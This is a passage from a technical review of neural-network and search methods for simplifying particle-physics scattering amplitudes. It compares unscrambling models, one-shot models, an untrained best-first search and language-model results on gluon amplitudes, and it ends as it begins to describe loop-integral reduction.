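| One-shot model | 176 (1.8%) | 414 (4.0%) | 304 (3.1%) |
| Ratio | 16 | 11.5 | 4.8 |
| **Source-relative failures** | | | |
| Unscrambling model | 3 (0.03%) | 7 (0.07%) | 16 (0.16%) |
| One-shot model | 119 (1.2%) | 399 (3.9%) | 302 (3.0%) |
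| Ratio | 40 | 57 | 19 |

These counts are reliable. The one-shot models' source-relative failure rates match those Cheung and colleagues published for 20 guesses. Fei and Liu later ran both kinds of model and got almost the same target-relative results, although they counted only the brackets in the numerator.

The preprint describes the improvement over earlier methods as "factors of 5 to 80". The failure counts give factors of 16, 11.5 and 4.8 for amplitudes, and 399/6, or about 67, for dilogarithms. The 80 probably comes from rounded success rates of 92% and 99.9%, which leave failure rates of 8% and 0.1%. The dilogarithm ratio is very uncertain because it is based on only six failures, and the true value could be anywhere from about 30 to 180.

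The advantage shrinks as the number of particles grows, partly because the one-shot model did better at six points than at five. The six-point test lacks many of the longest problems, which may have helped that model. Cheung and colleagues discarded every expression longer than 1,000 symbols, which removed 2% of five-point expressions, 8% of six-point expressions, and almost 15% of six-point expressions scrambled three times.

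The comparison also depends on how many guesses the one-shot model gets. With 100 guesses, its source-relative failure rates were about a third of those in the table. They would still be roughly 13, 19 and 6 times those of the unscrambling model. But extra guesses take little time. Fei and Liu measured about 0.17 seconds for 20 guesses on a graphics processor, while the unscrambling model averaged 1.6, 3.8 and 6.6 seconds per expression on one ordinary processor core.

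### Which expressions fail

Most of the unscrambling model's failures have targets with three terms, the largest number in the test.

| Terms in target | Four-point | Five-point | Six-point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 / 3 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 2 |
| 1 | 0 / 32 | 1 / 35 | 7 / 35 |
| 2 | 2 / 53 | 5 / 114 | 9 / 89 |
| 3 | 8 / 88 | 30 / 264 | 47 / 178 |

*Target-relative failures: unscrambling model / one-shot model.*

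Expressions with three-term targets make up only a fifth of the test set but account for 85 of the model's 110 failures. At six points, the model fails on 2.0% of these expressions and 0.2% of the rest. It also fails more often on inputs with many brackets. When it fails, its output usually has too many terms rather than too many brackets. The one-shot model does even worse on three-term targets, failing on 12.4% of such expressions at five points.

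In 84 of its 110 failures, the unscrambling model still made the expression simpler. By contrast, in 820 of the one-shot model's 894 failures, none of its 20 guesses was both correct and simpler than the input.

The two models mostly fail on different expressions. Shih reports that the unscrambling model solves 97.2%, 98.1% and 96.4% of the four-, five- and six-particle expressions that the one-shot model fails to solve. Neither model solves the remaining 5, 8 and 11 expressions, so running both would cut the failure rate to about 0.1% or less in each case.

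Shih calls the two sets of failures "nearly disjoint", which is true of the one-shot model's failures but less true of his own model's. The one-shot model also fails on 5 of the unscrambling model's 11 four-point failures. Across the three test sets, both models fail on 24 expressions. About 4 would be expected if the failures were unrelated, so some expressions are evidently hard for both methods.

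Some targets are not as short as possible, which makes the target-relative standard lenient in places. In one five-point problem that Fei and Liu examined, the target has three terms with the common factor ⟨45⟩[25]. What multiplies this factor is

⟨25⟩[12] + ⟨35⟩[13] + ⟨45⟩[14],

which is zero by momentum conservation. A program could leave three terms here and pass, although the correct answer is 0. This leniency applies equally to both models, so it affects the success rates more than the comparison between them.

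### Five gluons in 1,024 forms

The length of the five-gluon expression depends on the reference direction chosen for each gluon's polarisation. Cheung and colleagues used the direction of one of the other gluons, which gives four choices for each of the five. The resulting 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations each produce a different expression for the same amplitude. These expressions range from 8 to 228 terms, and the longest has 2,736 brackets in its numerator, 12 per term.

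All of them are equal, apart from an overall sign in some versions, to the five-gluon Parke–Taylor formula, ⟨12⟩³ / (⟨15⟩⟨23⟩⟨34⟩⟨45⟩).

Aurélien Dersy sent the expressions to Shih, who tried every tenth one from number 0 to number 1020, for a total of 103 test cases. These expressions came from a standard calculation, not from scrambling a short expression, so they test whether a network trained on scrambles can handle such output.

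### Finding terms that belong together

The network can take at most 25 terms of these expressions at a time. Shih chose them using the grouping network from Cheung and colleagues, an encoder that turns each term into a list of numbers. Terms that are likely to combine should get similar lists.

Cheung and colleagues trained the encoder on small sets of terms that add up to zero. To make a set, they took a one-term expression, scrambled it with a single identity, and put the original and the result over a common denominator. The replacement

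⟨12⟩ → (⟨13⟩⟨25⟩ − ⟨15⟩⟨23⟩) / ⟨35⟩,

for example, gives the set −⟨12⟩⟨35⟩, ⟨13⟩⟨25⟩ and −⟨15⟩⟨23⟩. They made about 1.15 million of these sets for five particles.

The similarity s of two terms is the cosine of the angle between their lists, considered as directions in space. It is 1 if the lists point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For a term i and another term p from its set, training minimises

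−log [ exp(s(i,p)/τ) / Σₐ exp(s(i,a)/τ) ],

where a runs over all the other terms in the current batch and τ = 0.15. This is called contrastive learning because the loss depends on how the correct partner compares with the other terms. Suppose the batch contains only one partner, with a similarity of 0.9, and one unrelated term, with a similarity of 0.3. The fraction is then e⁶/(e⁶ + e²) = 98%, and the loss is only 0.02. If both similarities were 0.6, the fraction would be 50% and the loss 0.69.

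An encoder can also reach a fairly low loss by learning only how terms respond to rescaling a particle's spinors. All terms of an amplitude must respond identically, but terms from unrelated amplitudes usually do not, so the encoder could identify most partners in a randomly chosen batch from this response alone. It would then be useless on a real amplitude, because it would give all the terms similar lists. Cheung and colleagues prevented this by putting many sets that respond identically in each batch.

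The researchers then tested the encoder on pairs of terms separated by a known number of identities. With shared brackets removed, five-point terms had an average similarity of 0.90 when they were one identity apart and 0.35 when they were four apart. The encoder had trained only on terms one identity apart, so it had learned something more general about which terms are related. However, the similarities varied widely around these averages, and a group can easily include unrelated terms or miss useful ones.

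### The greedy phase

Shih's program first tries to shorten the expression quickly, as follows:

1. It uses the encoder to compute the similarity of every pair of terms, ignoring their numerical coefficients.
2. It takes each term in turn as a reference and groups it with the terms most similar to it, up to a total of 25. Only terms with a similarity above a cut-off can join.
3. It factors out any brackets that all terms in the group share.
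4. It gives the rest of the group to the policy network, makes one move, and keeps the result only if the number of terms has fallen. It then adds the group back to the other terms.
5. After going through all the reference terms, it cancels common factors in the whole expression and begins another pass with new similarities.

The cut-off starts at 0.6 and drops to 0.5 and then 0.4 in later passes, so the program gradually allows less closely related terms into a group. It makes up to 100 passes, and after each one it puts numbers into the expression to catch programming errors in splitting or reassembling it.

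The five-point expression that reduces to the Parke–Taylor formula in one move contains a good group. Three of the expression's four terms share the factor ⟨13⟩⟨24⟩, and factoring it out leaves −[13][45] + [14][35] − [15][34]. The network then only has to suggest replacing [13] with ([14][35] − [15][34])/[45] to make all three terms cancel.

In Shih's test, this phase cut the average length from 90 terms to about 32. It reduced 17 of the 103 forms, including one with 146 terms, to the Parke–Taylor formula. The program got stuck on the other 86 because it accepts only moves that reduce the number of terms.

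### The size of the five-point network

The limit of 25 terms does not match Shih's description of the five-point network. The preprint gives the network ten slots for terms, and the count of 4,180 possible moves depends on that number. With 25 slots, there would be 20 × 26 × 19 = 9,880. Shih's seminar slides also give a limit of ten.

The two limits could refer to different things. A transformer without position codes can process any number of terms, so the network might take 25 terms as input but be able to rewrite only ten of them individually. It could still replace a bracket across all 25 terms.

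It seems more likely that Shih used a five-point network with more slots and did not update the description. About 15% of the five-point expressions that Cheung and colleagues generated had more than ten terms, which would have been a good reason to enlarge the network. Fei and Liu, who ran the released networks, also mention a ten-term limit for the four-point network but not for the five-point one. The discrepancy does not affect whether the simplified amplitudes are correct, but a network rebuilt from the preprint might be too small for the gluon test.

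### Beam search

The 86 remaining forms went to a beam search that keeps the 20 best expressions at each step. It ranks them by number of terms and breaks ties by number of brackets.

At every step, the program forms groups of terms from each of the 20 expressions, using every term as a reference with each of the three cut-offs. It applies the network's highest-rated legal move to each group and puts the result back into the expression. A 32-term expression has up to 32 × 3 = 96 groups, so 20 such expressions can produce up to 1,920 new ones. The program then keeps the best 20 from the new and previous expressions combined.

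Unlike the greedy phase, beam search can keep an expression that is no shorter than the one it came from, as long as it is among the best 20. If an old expression survives into the next step, the program skips the moves it has already tried and applies the ones the network ranks next. It also records every expression it has visited to avoid returning to them. The search stops after 20 steps in a row without improvement, or after 200 to 300 steps in total. Shih spread the work of each step over a computing cluster.

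The beam search solved all 86 forms. The hardest, number 990, started with 178 terms and took 98 steps. These are steps of the search, not moves in the final derivation, and many may have been dead ends. Fei and Liu's search later found a derivation of 34 moves for the same form.

The earlier method from Cheung and colleagues used the same encoder to group terms but a one-shot model to simplify each group. It fully simplified fewer than half of the forms with more than 100 terms. Shih's program simplified every such form in his sample.

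### What makes the gluon test easier than it looks

If the sample is representative, a perfect score on 103 forms is compatible with up to about 28 failures among all 1,024. The sample also missed some of the most difficult forms. The preprint's conclusion mentions amplitudes with up to 228 terms, but Fei and Liu identify the 228-term form as number 1023, and Shih tried only multiples of ten. The sample also left out number 935, which required the most effort in Fei and Liu's search.

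All the forms are also versions of one amplitude, whose short form physicists have known since 1986. They no longer need Feynman diagrams to get it. Dixon (2026), in *AI for Theory Data*, a set of seminar slides, explains that amplitudes break up into simpler amplitudes in special limits. Physicists use this property to build large amplitudes from small ones, a method called on-shell recursion. For five gluons, it amounts to taking the Parke–Taylor formula for four,

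⟨12⟩⁴ / (⟨12⟩⟨23⟩⟨34⟩⟨41⟩),

and multiplying it by ⟨41⟩/(⟨45⟩⟨51⟩). The factors of ⟨41⟩ cancel, and the result is the five-gluon formula.

Shih says one reason to test the method on tree-level amplitudes is that recursion guarantees they have compact forms. Simplification can also be useful where recursion is available, because recursion can itself produce long expressions, as Fei and Liu point out. They add that long expressions also come from general algebra software and from methods that reconstruct a formula from numerical values. But Shih tested only expressions from Feynman diagrams, for an amplitude that recursion gives in one line.

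Five gluons are a favourable case because every nonzero tree-level amplitude for four or five gluons belongs to the Parke–Taylor family and reduces to one term. Longer answers first appear with six gluons. The program can also stop when it reaches one term, since a nonzero expression cannot have fewer, whereas a longer expression might still simplify further.

Cheung and colleagues had tried their method on a wider range of processes. It reduced a 298-term amplitude for three scalar particles and two gravitons, the hypothetical carriers of gravity, to

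⟨12⟩⟨13⟩⟨23⟩/(⟨24⟩⟨25⟩⟨45⟩) × ( [14][35]/(⟨14⟩⟨35⟩) − [15][34]/(⟨15⟩⟨34⟩) ).

This took about 30 minutes. It also reduced a 29-term amplitude for four scalars and one graviton to three terms. As far as they knew, neither short form had appeared in print before. Shih's test had a much higher success rate on long expressions but produced no new formula.

### How much the search contributes

Beam search solved 86 of the 103 gluon forms. Without it, Shih's program would have done worse than the earlier method, because the greedy phase alone solved only 17% of the forms. The earlier method probably solved at least 30% of the full set, since its success rate fell below half only at about 100 terms and 62% of the 1,024 forms have no more than that. Cheung and colleagues ran the earlier method several times on each form with different cut-offs and kept the best result, which helped its success rate.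 Even so, the improvement on long expressions came from adding beam search, not from replacing the one-shot model with a policy network.

Cheung and colleagues had already noted that their program could get stuck when simplifying an expression required first making it more complicated. They suggested adding a tree search that allowed such steps.

The policy network still guides the search. A group of terms may allow hundreds or thousands of moves, and the program makes only the one the network ranks highest. A network trained on scrambles of one to three identities ranked moves well enough for the search to finish every time, on expressions much longer than its training examples. This is good evidence that training on scrambles carries over to real calculations.

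It is harder to tell how much the network improves on a simpler way of choosing moves, because Shih did not run the same beam search with random moves or with a fixed rule, such as picking the move that leaves the fewest brackets. The network may make the search much faster, but it is not essential for simplifying these amplitudes, since Fei and Liu later reduced all 1,024 forms without one.

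## Simplifying amplitudes by search, without training

In November 2026, Fei and Liu published a program that simplifies amplitudes without a neural network. It uses the same three families of identities as the unscrambling model, but it tries every legal move and measures the results, whereas the model predicts a good move. The program solved every problem in the published amplitude test sets and all 1,024 forms of the five-gluon amplitude. Shih's preprint tested the trained networks only against other trained networks, so this program provides the missing comparison with an untrained method.

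### Continuing from the smallest expression

The program keeps a list of expressions that it has found but not yet worked on. At the start, the list contains only the input. The program then repeats four steps:

1. Take the smallest expression off the list.
2. Try every legal move on it.
3. Tidy up each result by multiplying out the numerator, collecting like terms, and cancelling brackets that the whole numerator shares with the denominator.
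4. Add the results to the list, leaving out any expression that has come up before.

The last rule prevents loops. The program stores each expression with the move that produced it, so it can print a full derivation of its answer. It stops when it reaches the target's size, if it has a target, or when it runs out of moves or time, and returns the smallest expression it has found.

Size means the number of brackets in the numerator, and the number of terms breaks ties. Brackets shared by all terms count once. For example, ⟨12⟩⟨23⟩⟨34⟩ + ⟨12⟩⟨23⟩⟨45⟩ has a size of 4, because the shared brackets ⟨12⟩ and ⟨23⟩ each count once. Shih's beam search instead ranked expressions by the number of terms first, then by the number of brackets.

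Most of the computation is in step 2. The four-term expression that reduces to the Parke–Taylor formula in one move has up to 532 legal moves. The standard budget is 60,000 moves per problem, enough to try every move on about 110 expressions of that length.

The search can simplify expressions that have to grow before they shrink. It keeps longer results on its list and returns to them after it has dealt with everything smaller. Fei and Liu illustrate this with a schematic example that starts from an expression with 35 brackets. One possible move gives an expression with 40, which stays on the list while the program works its way down to one with 12. The only new result from there has 45 brackets, so the program goes back to a waiting expression with 28, gets from that to 21, and again finds only something longer. The smallest expression left on the list is now the one with 40 brackets, and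 it leads to 18 and then to 3. The final derivation leaves out the detours and is 35 → 40 → 18 → 3.

Fei and Liu also handle denominators that contain sums, such as

S = ⟨26⟩[65] + ⟨21⟩[15].

Factors like this often appear in formulas from on-shell recursion. Some cause spurious poles, where individual terms become infinite at S = 0 although the amplitude stays finite. The program treats S as a single unit and cancels it as soon as the numerator is divisible by it. In a test example that Fei and Liu constructed, the numerator has 12 terms and the denominator is ⟨35⟩[26]S. Two moves turn the numerator into ⟨34⟩⟨35⟩[26]S, so the expression simplifies to ⟨34⟩. The program found these two moves after trying 2,672.

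### An exact check at random points

Every move preserves the value of the expression, but a programming error could still produce a wrong answer. Cheung and colleagues checked their one-shot models' answers by substituting random momenta and comparing the results to nine digits. Fei and Liu also use random momenta, but they avoid rounding by calculating in a finite field.

The finite field here consists of the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime. Each operation keeps only the remainder after division by p. Fractions also become whole numbers. With p = 7, for example, 1/3 is 5, because 3 × 5 = 15 leaves a remainder of 1. All results are exact and smaller than p.

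To compare two expressions, the program chooses random spinors for the particles, except for the right-handed spinors of the last two, which it finds by solving the linear equations for momentum conservation. It then computes all the brackets from the spinors, so the Schouten identity holds automatically. The expressions N₁/D₁ and N₂/D₂ pass for these spinors if N₁D₂ and N₂D₁ leave the same remainder.

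Two different expressions rarely agree at a random point by accident. Once the program has solved for the last two spinors and cleared denominators, the difference N₁D₂ − N₂D₁ becomes a polynomial in the random numbers. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, a nonzero polynomial of degree d is zero at a random point with probability at most d/p. Fei and Liu use two values of p, the primes 2³¹ − 1 and 2³¹ − 19, with 16 points for each. Even for a polynomial of degree 1,000, the chance of an accidental match at one point is below one in two million, and the chance at all 32 points is around 10⁻²⁰⁰. Discarding points where a denominator is zero raises these chances slightly. The second prime guards against a difference whose coefficients all happen to be multiples of the first.

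Fei and Liu applied this check to every step of the search's derivations on the scrambled test expressions, and every step passed.

### Results on the published test sets

They ran all three methods on the sets that Cheung and colleagues had published, with the following results.

| | Four-point | Five-point | Six-point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test expressions | 10,020 | 10,270 | 9,934 |
| **Solved** | | | |
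| Search | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Unscrambling model | 99.90% | 99.63% | 99.39% |
| One-shot model, 20 guesses | 98.24% | 95.99% | 96.94% |
| **Average seconds per expression** | | | |
| Search | 0.021 | 0.088 | 0.317 |
| Unscrambling model | 1.56 | 3.77 | 6.56 |
| One-shot model (graphics processor) | 0.167 | 0.164 | 0.165 |

When each ran on one ordinary processor core, the search was about 74 times as fast as the unscrambling model for four-point amplitudes, 43 times as fast for five-point amplitudes and 21 times as fast for six-point amplitudes.

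Much of this difference in speed probably comes from how quickly the two programs do algebra rather than from the methods themselves. The test expressions are at most three scrambling moves from their targets, so the unscrambling model should need only a few moves to solve most of them, yet it takes seconds. The search program gets through thousands of moves per second even on the longest gluon expressions. A faster algebra program might make the unscrambling model much quicker without any change to the network.

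Both programs also stopped as soon as they reached the target's size. Without a target, the search would use its whole budget, so simplifying a new expression would take longer than these averages.

The targets are not always the shortest forms, either. When Fei and Liu let the search run without a target on 296 five-point problems, it beat the target in 32 of them, by 2 to 14 numerator brackets. One of those targets was

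(−[14][25] + [15][24]) / (⟨23⟩[12][14][34]²[45]).

By the Schouten identity, the numerator is −[12][45], which cancels against the denominator and leaves −1/(⟨23⟩[14][34]²). None of the 32 shorter outputs was shorter because it moved brackets into the denominator, so about one target in nine was longer than necessary. Cheung and colleagues' program had found a simpler form than the target in 7% of five-point cases.

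### Larger expressions

The published sets are too easy to show where the search starts to fail, so Fei and Liu generated 21,600 harder problems. They scrambled each target with 15, 20, 25 or 30 moves and limited the numerator to 60 to 250 brackets, this time counting shared brackets once for every term. They ran both the search, with its standard budget, and the unscrambling model, with Shih's original settings.

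| Limit on numerator brackets | Four-point | Five-point | Six-point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 / 98.6 | 100 / 99.8 | 100 / 99.7 |
| 150 | 99.6 / 88.3 | 99.9 / 90.0 | 100 / 95.8 |
| 250 | 99.7 / 64.8 | 98.8 / 62.8 | 97.0 / 72.8 |

*Percentage solved: search / unscrambling model, averaged over the four scramble lengths.*

The search failed on fewer than 80 of the 21,600 problems, while the unscrambling model lost 21 to 42 percentage points between the lowest and highest limits.

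One six-point problem shows the difference. It starts with 23 terms and 115 brackets, and its target has a single bracket in the numerator. The search found a 13-move solution after trying 31,108 moves. The unscrambling model only reduced the expression to 102 brackets. All 20 of the one-shot model's guesses were wrong, although its top guess had only four brackets and would have looked like a success.

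The search also takes more moves when expressions are larger. At six points, it tried a median of about 3,500 moves with a limit of 60 brackets and 28,500 with a limit of 250. If stopped after 10,000 moves, it would have solved 97% of six-point problems with the 60-bracket limit and 2% with the 250-bracket limit. As with the unscrambling model, the number of scrambling moves had little effect.

With longer searches, the program solved all but one of the remaining problems. The exception was a four-point expression with a 36-bracket target. The search got down to 44 brackets and had made no further progress after 4 billion moves. Fei and Liu then changed the measure of size so that shared brackets count once for every term, and the search solved the problem in 11 million moves. On another four-point problem, the search needed 29 million moves with the original measure and 4,738 with the new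 one.

Given enough time, the search solved every problem in the set using only the alternative measure, but with a limit of 240,000 moves it solved slightly fewer than with the original. Neither measure is clearly better. A program that ran both might avoid most of these very long searches, but Fei and Liu did not test one that switches between them.

### From 228 terms to one

For the five-gluon amplitude, the search ran without a target and with a budget of 4 million moves. It reduced all 1,024 forms to the Parke–Taylor formula, including the 921 that Shih had left out of his sample of 103. It found the formula after a median of 96,400 moves. Three of the forms stand out:

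| Form | Terms | Moves in the solution | Moves tried | Time on one core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1023, the longest | 228 | 18 | 131,000 | 49 seconds |
| 990, the hardest in Shih's sample | 178 | 34 | 283,000 | 74 seconds |
| 935, the hardest for the search | 150 | 108 | 3,110,000 | 400 seconds |

The times come from separate runs that stopped on reaching the formula.

Form 1023 starts with 2,736 brackets, or 12 in each of its 228 terms. The first move cuts this to 1,375. Every term must have the same number of brackets, so this is almost certainly 125 terms with 11 brackets each, about 100 fewer terms than before. The second move leaves 1,140 brackets. The count falls with every move until 8 brackets are left, and the eighteenth move leaves the 3 in ⟨12⟩³. Of the 18 moves, 13 use momentum conservation, 4 use the Schouten identity and 1 uses a momentum-squared identity.

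The last step probably merges two terms of four brackets each. For example, momentum conservation gives

⟨12⟩²(⟨13⟩[35] + ⟨14⟩[45]) = −⟨12⟩³[25],

and [25] can then cancel against the denominator.

The search made few detours before finding this solution. With 19 versions of the identities for each bracket, the original expression has up to about 52,000 legal moves, the next has 26,000 and the one after that has 22,000. Those three expressions could account for about 100,000 of the 131,000 moves the program tried.

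Length is only a rough guide to difficulty. Form 935 has 78 fewer terms than form 1023 but took 24 times as many moves to solve.

### Was training needed?

The amplitudes that Shih tested can be simplified without training, by trying every move and continuing from the smallest result. The problem was easier than it looked because the search never examines most of the roughly 900 million ways to choose two moves in a row at six points.

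The bracket count seems to be a much better guide than one might expect. The expression gets shorter at every step in the move lists that Fei and Liu printed for the 115-bracket problem and the example with S, and also in the solution for the 228-term form. A search that could only shrink expressions could have followed all three. Fei and Liu did not report how many of their other solutions include temporary growth, so it is unclear how often the search needs the waiting list.

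The preprint's main finding, that a network that chooses moves does better than one that writes out the answer directly, still holds. But Shih had noted that a simple best-first search beat reinforcement learning on dilogarithms, and the preprint has no such comparison for amplitudes. Its high success rates were therefore weaker evidence that training helps than they appeared.

The comparison may also understate how well the unscrambling model handles larger expressions. Many of the four-point problems exceeded the released network's input limits, and Fei and Liu did not run the grouping and beam search that Shih had added for long expressions. With those additions, the five-point network solved every gluon form Shih tried.

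Even then, the network may not have saved many moves. Form 990 took 98 steps of beam search, after an initial phase had already shortened the expression. A step on 20 expressions of 32 terms each can involve up to 1,920 moves, so the beam search may have tried as many as 190,000, compared with 283,000 for the untrained search. The beam search's actual number could be much lower, because many groups of terms coincide and expressions shrink during the search, but Shih did not report it.

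The search might do worse on amplitudes with more than six particles, which Fei and Liu did not test. With eight particles, there are 56 brackets and 93 versions of the identities for each, so there are up to 5,208 ways to replace a bracket throughout an expression, compared with 960 for six particles. The expressions are also likely to be longer.

They did not test it on dilogarithms either. The number of terms is a poor guide there because reflection and inversion leave it unchanged, so a search could spend a long time moving among equally long versions of the same sum. The search might need a different measure of size, such as one that also counts the degrees of the polynomials.

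Memory also limits the search, because the list of waiting expressions keeps growing. In the search that ran to 4 billion moves, storing the list took a lot of memory. Fei and Liu suggest moving the list to disk, which would be slower, or limiting its length, which might discard the expression that leads to the answer.

The search has also not yet been shown to work on amplitudes with complicated answers. In a preliminary test on six gluons, three of them with spin against their motion, it cut the numerator from 126 terms to 32 but kept the original denominator. Physicists can write some of these amplitudes as a sum of two fractions with different denominators, but the search would not find that form because it keeps everything over a single denominator.

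### Coding agents and general-purpose models

Fei and Liu point to another way to simplify amplitudes, in which AI agents rewrite the program that computes them. Gu and Krippendorf (2026), in *Scattering Amplitudes as Programs*, gave OpenAI's Codex a correct but inefficient program and asked it for improved versions. A separate program, which the agent could not change, checked each version against known values and scored it. The best versions became starting points for further changes.

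One of their experiments rewarded programs whose terms cancel less. For each set of momenta, they added up the sizes of the terms and divided by the size of the answer:

κ = (|T₁| + |T₂| + …) / |T₁ + T₂ + …|

If κ is 100, the combined size of the terms is 100 times what remains after they cancel, and rounding errors matter correspondingly more. The score depended on the value of κ that only 5% of momenta exceeded. The average of this value over four gluon amplitudes fell from about 46 to 4.5. The amplitudes started with 8 to 13 terms each and ended with 2 for six gluons and 3 for seven. The agent submitted 18 versions in about an hour and a half of working time.

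Unlike in unscrambling, the agent did not have to derive its answer from a given expression by valid moves, and it could replace the whole method of calculation. Its first version switched to a type of formula known from the literature, which the model may have seen in training. The result is a program that computes numbers, and Gu and Krippendorf confirmed the cancellations numerically but did not prove them algebraically. However, the agent could change the denominators, whereas Fei and Liu's search can only cancel factors in them.

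General-purpose language models can also shorten formulas directly. Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026), in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, studied amplitudes in which only one gluon has its spin against its motion. Textbook arguments say that these are zero, but the physicists found an exception when the momenta are aligned in a way that ordinary real momenta do not allow. The amplitude then depends only on signs. Write sg₁₂ for the sign of [12], which is +1 or −1. For four gluons, the amplitude is

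½(sg₂₃ sg₄₁ + sg₁₂ sg₃₄).

By six gluons, the formula has 32 terms. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), the physicists worked out these cases by hand, and GPT-5.2 Pro then found much simpler forms. They hold in a region where one gluon can be regarded as decaying into all the others. The four-gluon formula becomes

¼(sg₁₂ + sg₂₃)(sg₃₄ + sg₄₁),

and the 32 terms for six gluons become a product of four such factors. The model used the pattern to guess a formula for any number of gluons, and an internal OpenAI model proved it in about 12 hours. The physicists spent a further week checking the calculations by hand and writing the paper, the Harvard Gazette (2026) reported.

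The identities used by Shih and by Fei and Liu would not have produced this result. The two four-gluon formulas are equal because, in this region, either sg₁₂ = sg₂₃ or sg₃₄ = sg₄₁. That follows from inequalities between the momenta, which neither program can use. In *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), a five-particle expression with 44 terms similarly simplifies to a product of three factors in one region. OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026) credits GPT-5.2 Pro with helping to find the graviton result.

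These are individual successes, so they do not give a success rate to compare with the search's. A language model can also make an algebraic mistake at any step, and the gluon result needed a separate proof. *Agentic Diagrammatica* (2026) argues that unreliability, rather than lack of ability, now limits such models in symbolic calculations. It has the model specify the calculation and trusted software carry out the algebra. The unscrambling model avoids wrong answers in the same way.

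### Using a network to guide the search

Fei and Liu propose that a trained model could still help by ranking the waiting expressions in place of the bracket count, so that the search works through fewer of them and needs less memory. DeepCubeA similarly uses a network's estimate of the remaining turns to decide which cube positions to explore. A learned ranking might help with problems like the four-point one that was still unsolved after 4 billion moves, since changing only how brackets are counted made it solvable.

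Ranking expressions would not reduce the algebra in each step, however, because the program would still have to try every move before it had anything to rank. A policy network could avoid most of that algebra by suggesting a few moves before any are tried. The two could be combined, with one network proposing moves and another choosing which result to continue from.

Results on a related problem suggest that a learned guide can help, but not always. Buchberger's algorithm puts systems of polynomial equations into a standard form, and its speed depends on the order in which it combines pairs of polynomials. In *Feature Engineered Reinforcement Learning for S-pair Selection in Buchberger's Algorithm* (2026), a learned rule for choosing pairs scored 25% to 53% better than a standard fixed rule on three families of problems. On another family, all three of the paper's learned rules did worse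 than a different fixed rule.

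## Extending the method to Feynman loop integrals

In April 2026, Shih posted a second preprint, which applies the unscrambling method to the loop integrals that physicists have to deal with before they can finish an amplitude. Its program, SAILIR (Self-supervised AI for Loop Integral Reduction), rewrites one complicated loop integral as a sum of simpler ones. It succeeded on all 16 integrals Shih tried. It was never faster than the established program he compared it with, but each of its processes used about 3 GB of memory, however complicated the integral was.

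### Loop integrals and their identities

A precise prediction can involve hundreds of loop integrals, and physicists avoid evaluating them all separately. Integrals from the same type of diagram form a family, whose members contain the same few factors raised to different powers. One of the simplest families has one loop momentum k and one factor:

I(a) = ∫ dᴰk / (m² − k²)ᵃ

Here m is the mass of the particle in the loop and D is the number of spacetime dimensions. Physicists keep D as a variable because many loop integrals are infinite when D is exactly 4.

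Integration by parts gives identities between the members of a family. They all start from the fact that the integral of a derivative over all momenta is zero in this setting. For this family, the derivative of k/(m² − k²)ᵃ with respect to k is

D/(m² − k²)ᵃ + 2a k²/(m² − k²)ᵃ⁺¹.

Writing k² as m² − (m² − k²) and integrating gives

(D − 2a) I(a) + 2a m² I(a+1) = 0.

For a = 1, this relation becomes I(2) = −(D−2)/(2m²) × I(1). For a = 2, it gives I(3) in terms of I(2), and therefore in terms of I(1). A physicist therefore only has to evaluate I(1), the family's one master integral. The review *Analytic Methods for Perturbative Quantum Chromodynamics* (2026) credits such relations with making higher-order calculations feasible.

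Shih's test family, called the triangle-box, has two loop momenta and seven factors, so seven whole numbers label each integral. The first six factors are propagators, which come from the diagram's internal lines, and the seventh can appear only in the numerator. In I[1,2,1,1,1,1,−3], for example, the second factor is squared in the denominator and the seventh is cubed in the numerator.

The propagators in the denominator determine an integral's sector, and removing some of them leads to a subsector. No identity can put a missing propagator into the denominator. In the one-factor family, this is because the term with I(a+1) has the coefficient 2a, which vanishes when a = 0. Reduction therefore stays within a sector and its subsectors.

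The triangle-box has nine basic identities, eight from integration by parts and one from the symmetries of special relativity. Given any seven whole numbers, called a seed, a program can turn each identity into an equation connecting integrals whose labels are close to the seed. Together, the identities reduce the whole family to 16 master integrals.

### Laporta's method

It isn't obvious which identities to use, and most choices make the expression more complicated. The standard solution, which Stefano Laporta published in 2000, is to use a great many at once. A program ranks all the integrals by difficulty and writes down every identity for every seed up to some limit. It then solves the resulting system of linear equations by Gaussian elimination, starting with the most difficult integrals. Those it cannot eliminate are the master integrals. The method works because each new seed in the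 triangle-box family adds nine equations, so the equations eventually outnumber the unknown integrals.

The drawback is the size of the system. Shih's easiest test integral has four more denominator powers than propagators. There are 210 ways to distribute up to four extra powers among six propagators and five possible numerator powers (0 to 4), which gives 1,050 seeds and 9,450 equations. For his hardest test integral, with seven extra powers and a numerator power of 7, the same count gives 13,728 seeds and 123,552 equations. These numbers cover only the sector with all six propagators. Subsectors can add many more, because a propagator missing from the denominator can appear in the numerator.

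Current research problems are much larger. *SecRed* (Niu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-loop family for which Laporta's method would have to generate about 10 billion equations before the first elimination. *Efficient AI-Inspired Reduction of Feynman Integrals via Tube Seeding* (Berman, Charton and colleagues, 2026) reports that reductions sometimes take millions of processor hours and terabytes of memory. Shih calls this the "memory wall" in his seminar slides, and SAILIR is an attempt to avoid it by choosing identities one at a time.

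### From one integral to many

For dilogarithms and amplitudes, both training and use go from a long expression to a short one. But a loop integral starts as a single term and ends as a sum of up to 16 master integrals, usually with much longer sums in between, so the number of terms doesn't measure progress.

SAILIR instead measures how complicated each integral is. It gives each one a level (Shih calls it a "weight"), which consists of the total denominator power and the total numerator power. For example, I[1,2,1,1,1,1,−3] has level (7,3). The program compares the denominator powers first, so (7,3) is higher than (7,2), which is higher than (6,3).

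Each training example still starts from a simple expression, here a corner integral, in which every propagator in the denominator has power 1 and the numerator is empty. The generator adds 5 to 20 identities, each multiplied by a random factor. Each identity equals zero, so adding them doesn't change the value. The network then learns to turn these sums back into corner integrals, which is the opposite of the real task.

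### Undoing a scramble from the top

An oracle trajectory normally undoes the scrambling moves in reverse order. That order would be of little use here because the network should learn to remove the most complicated integral first, so Shih rearranged the steps. He could do this because the scramble is a sum, and the order in which the generator added the identities does not affect the result.

The one-factor family provides a small example. With D = 5 and m² = 1, its first two identities are

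3 I(1) + 2 I(2) = 0 and I(2) + 4 I(3) = 0.

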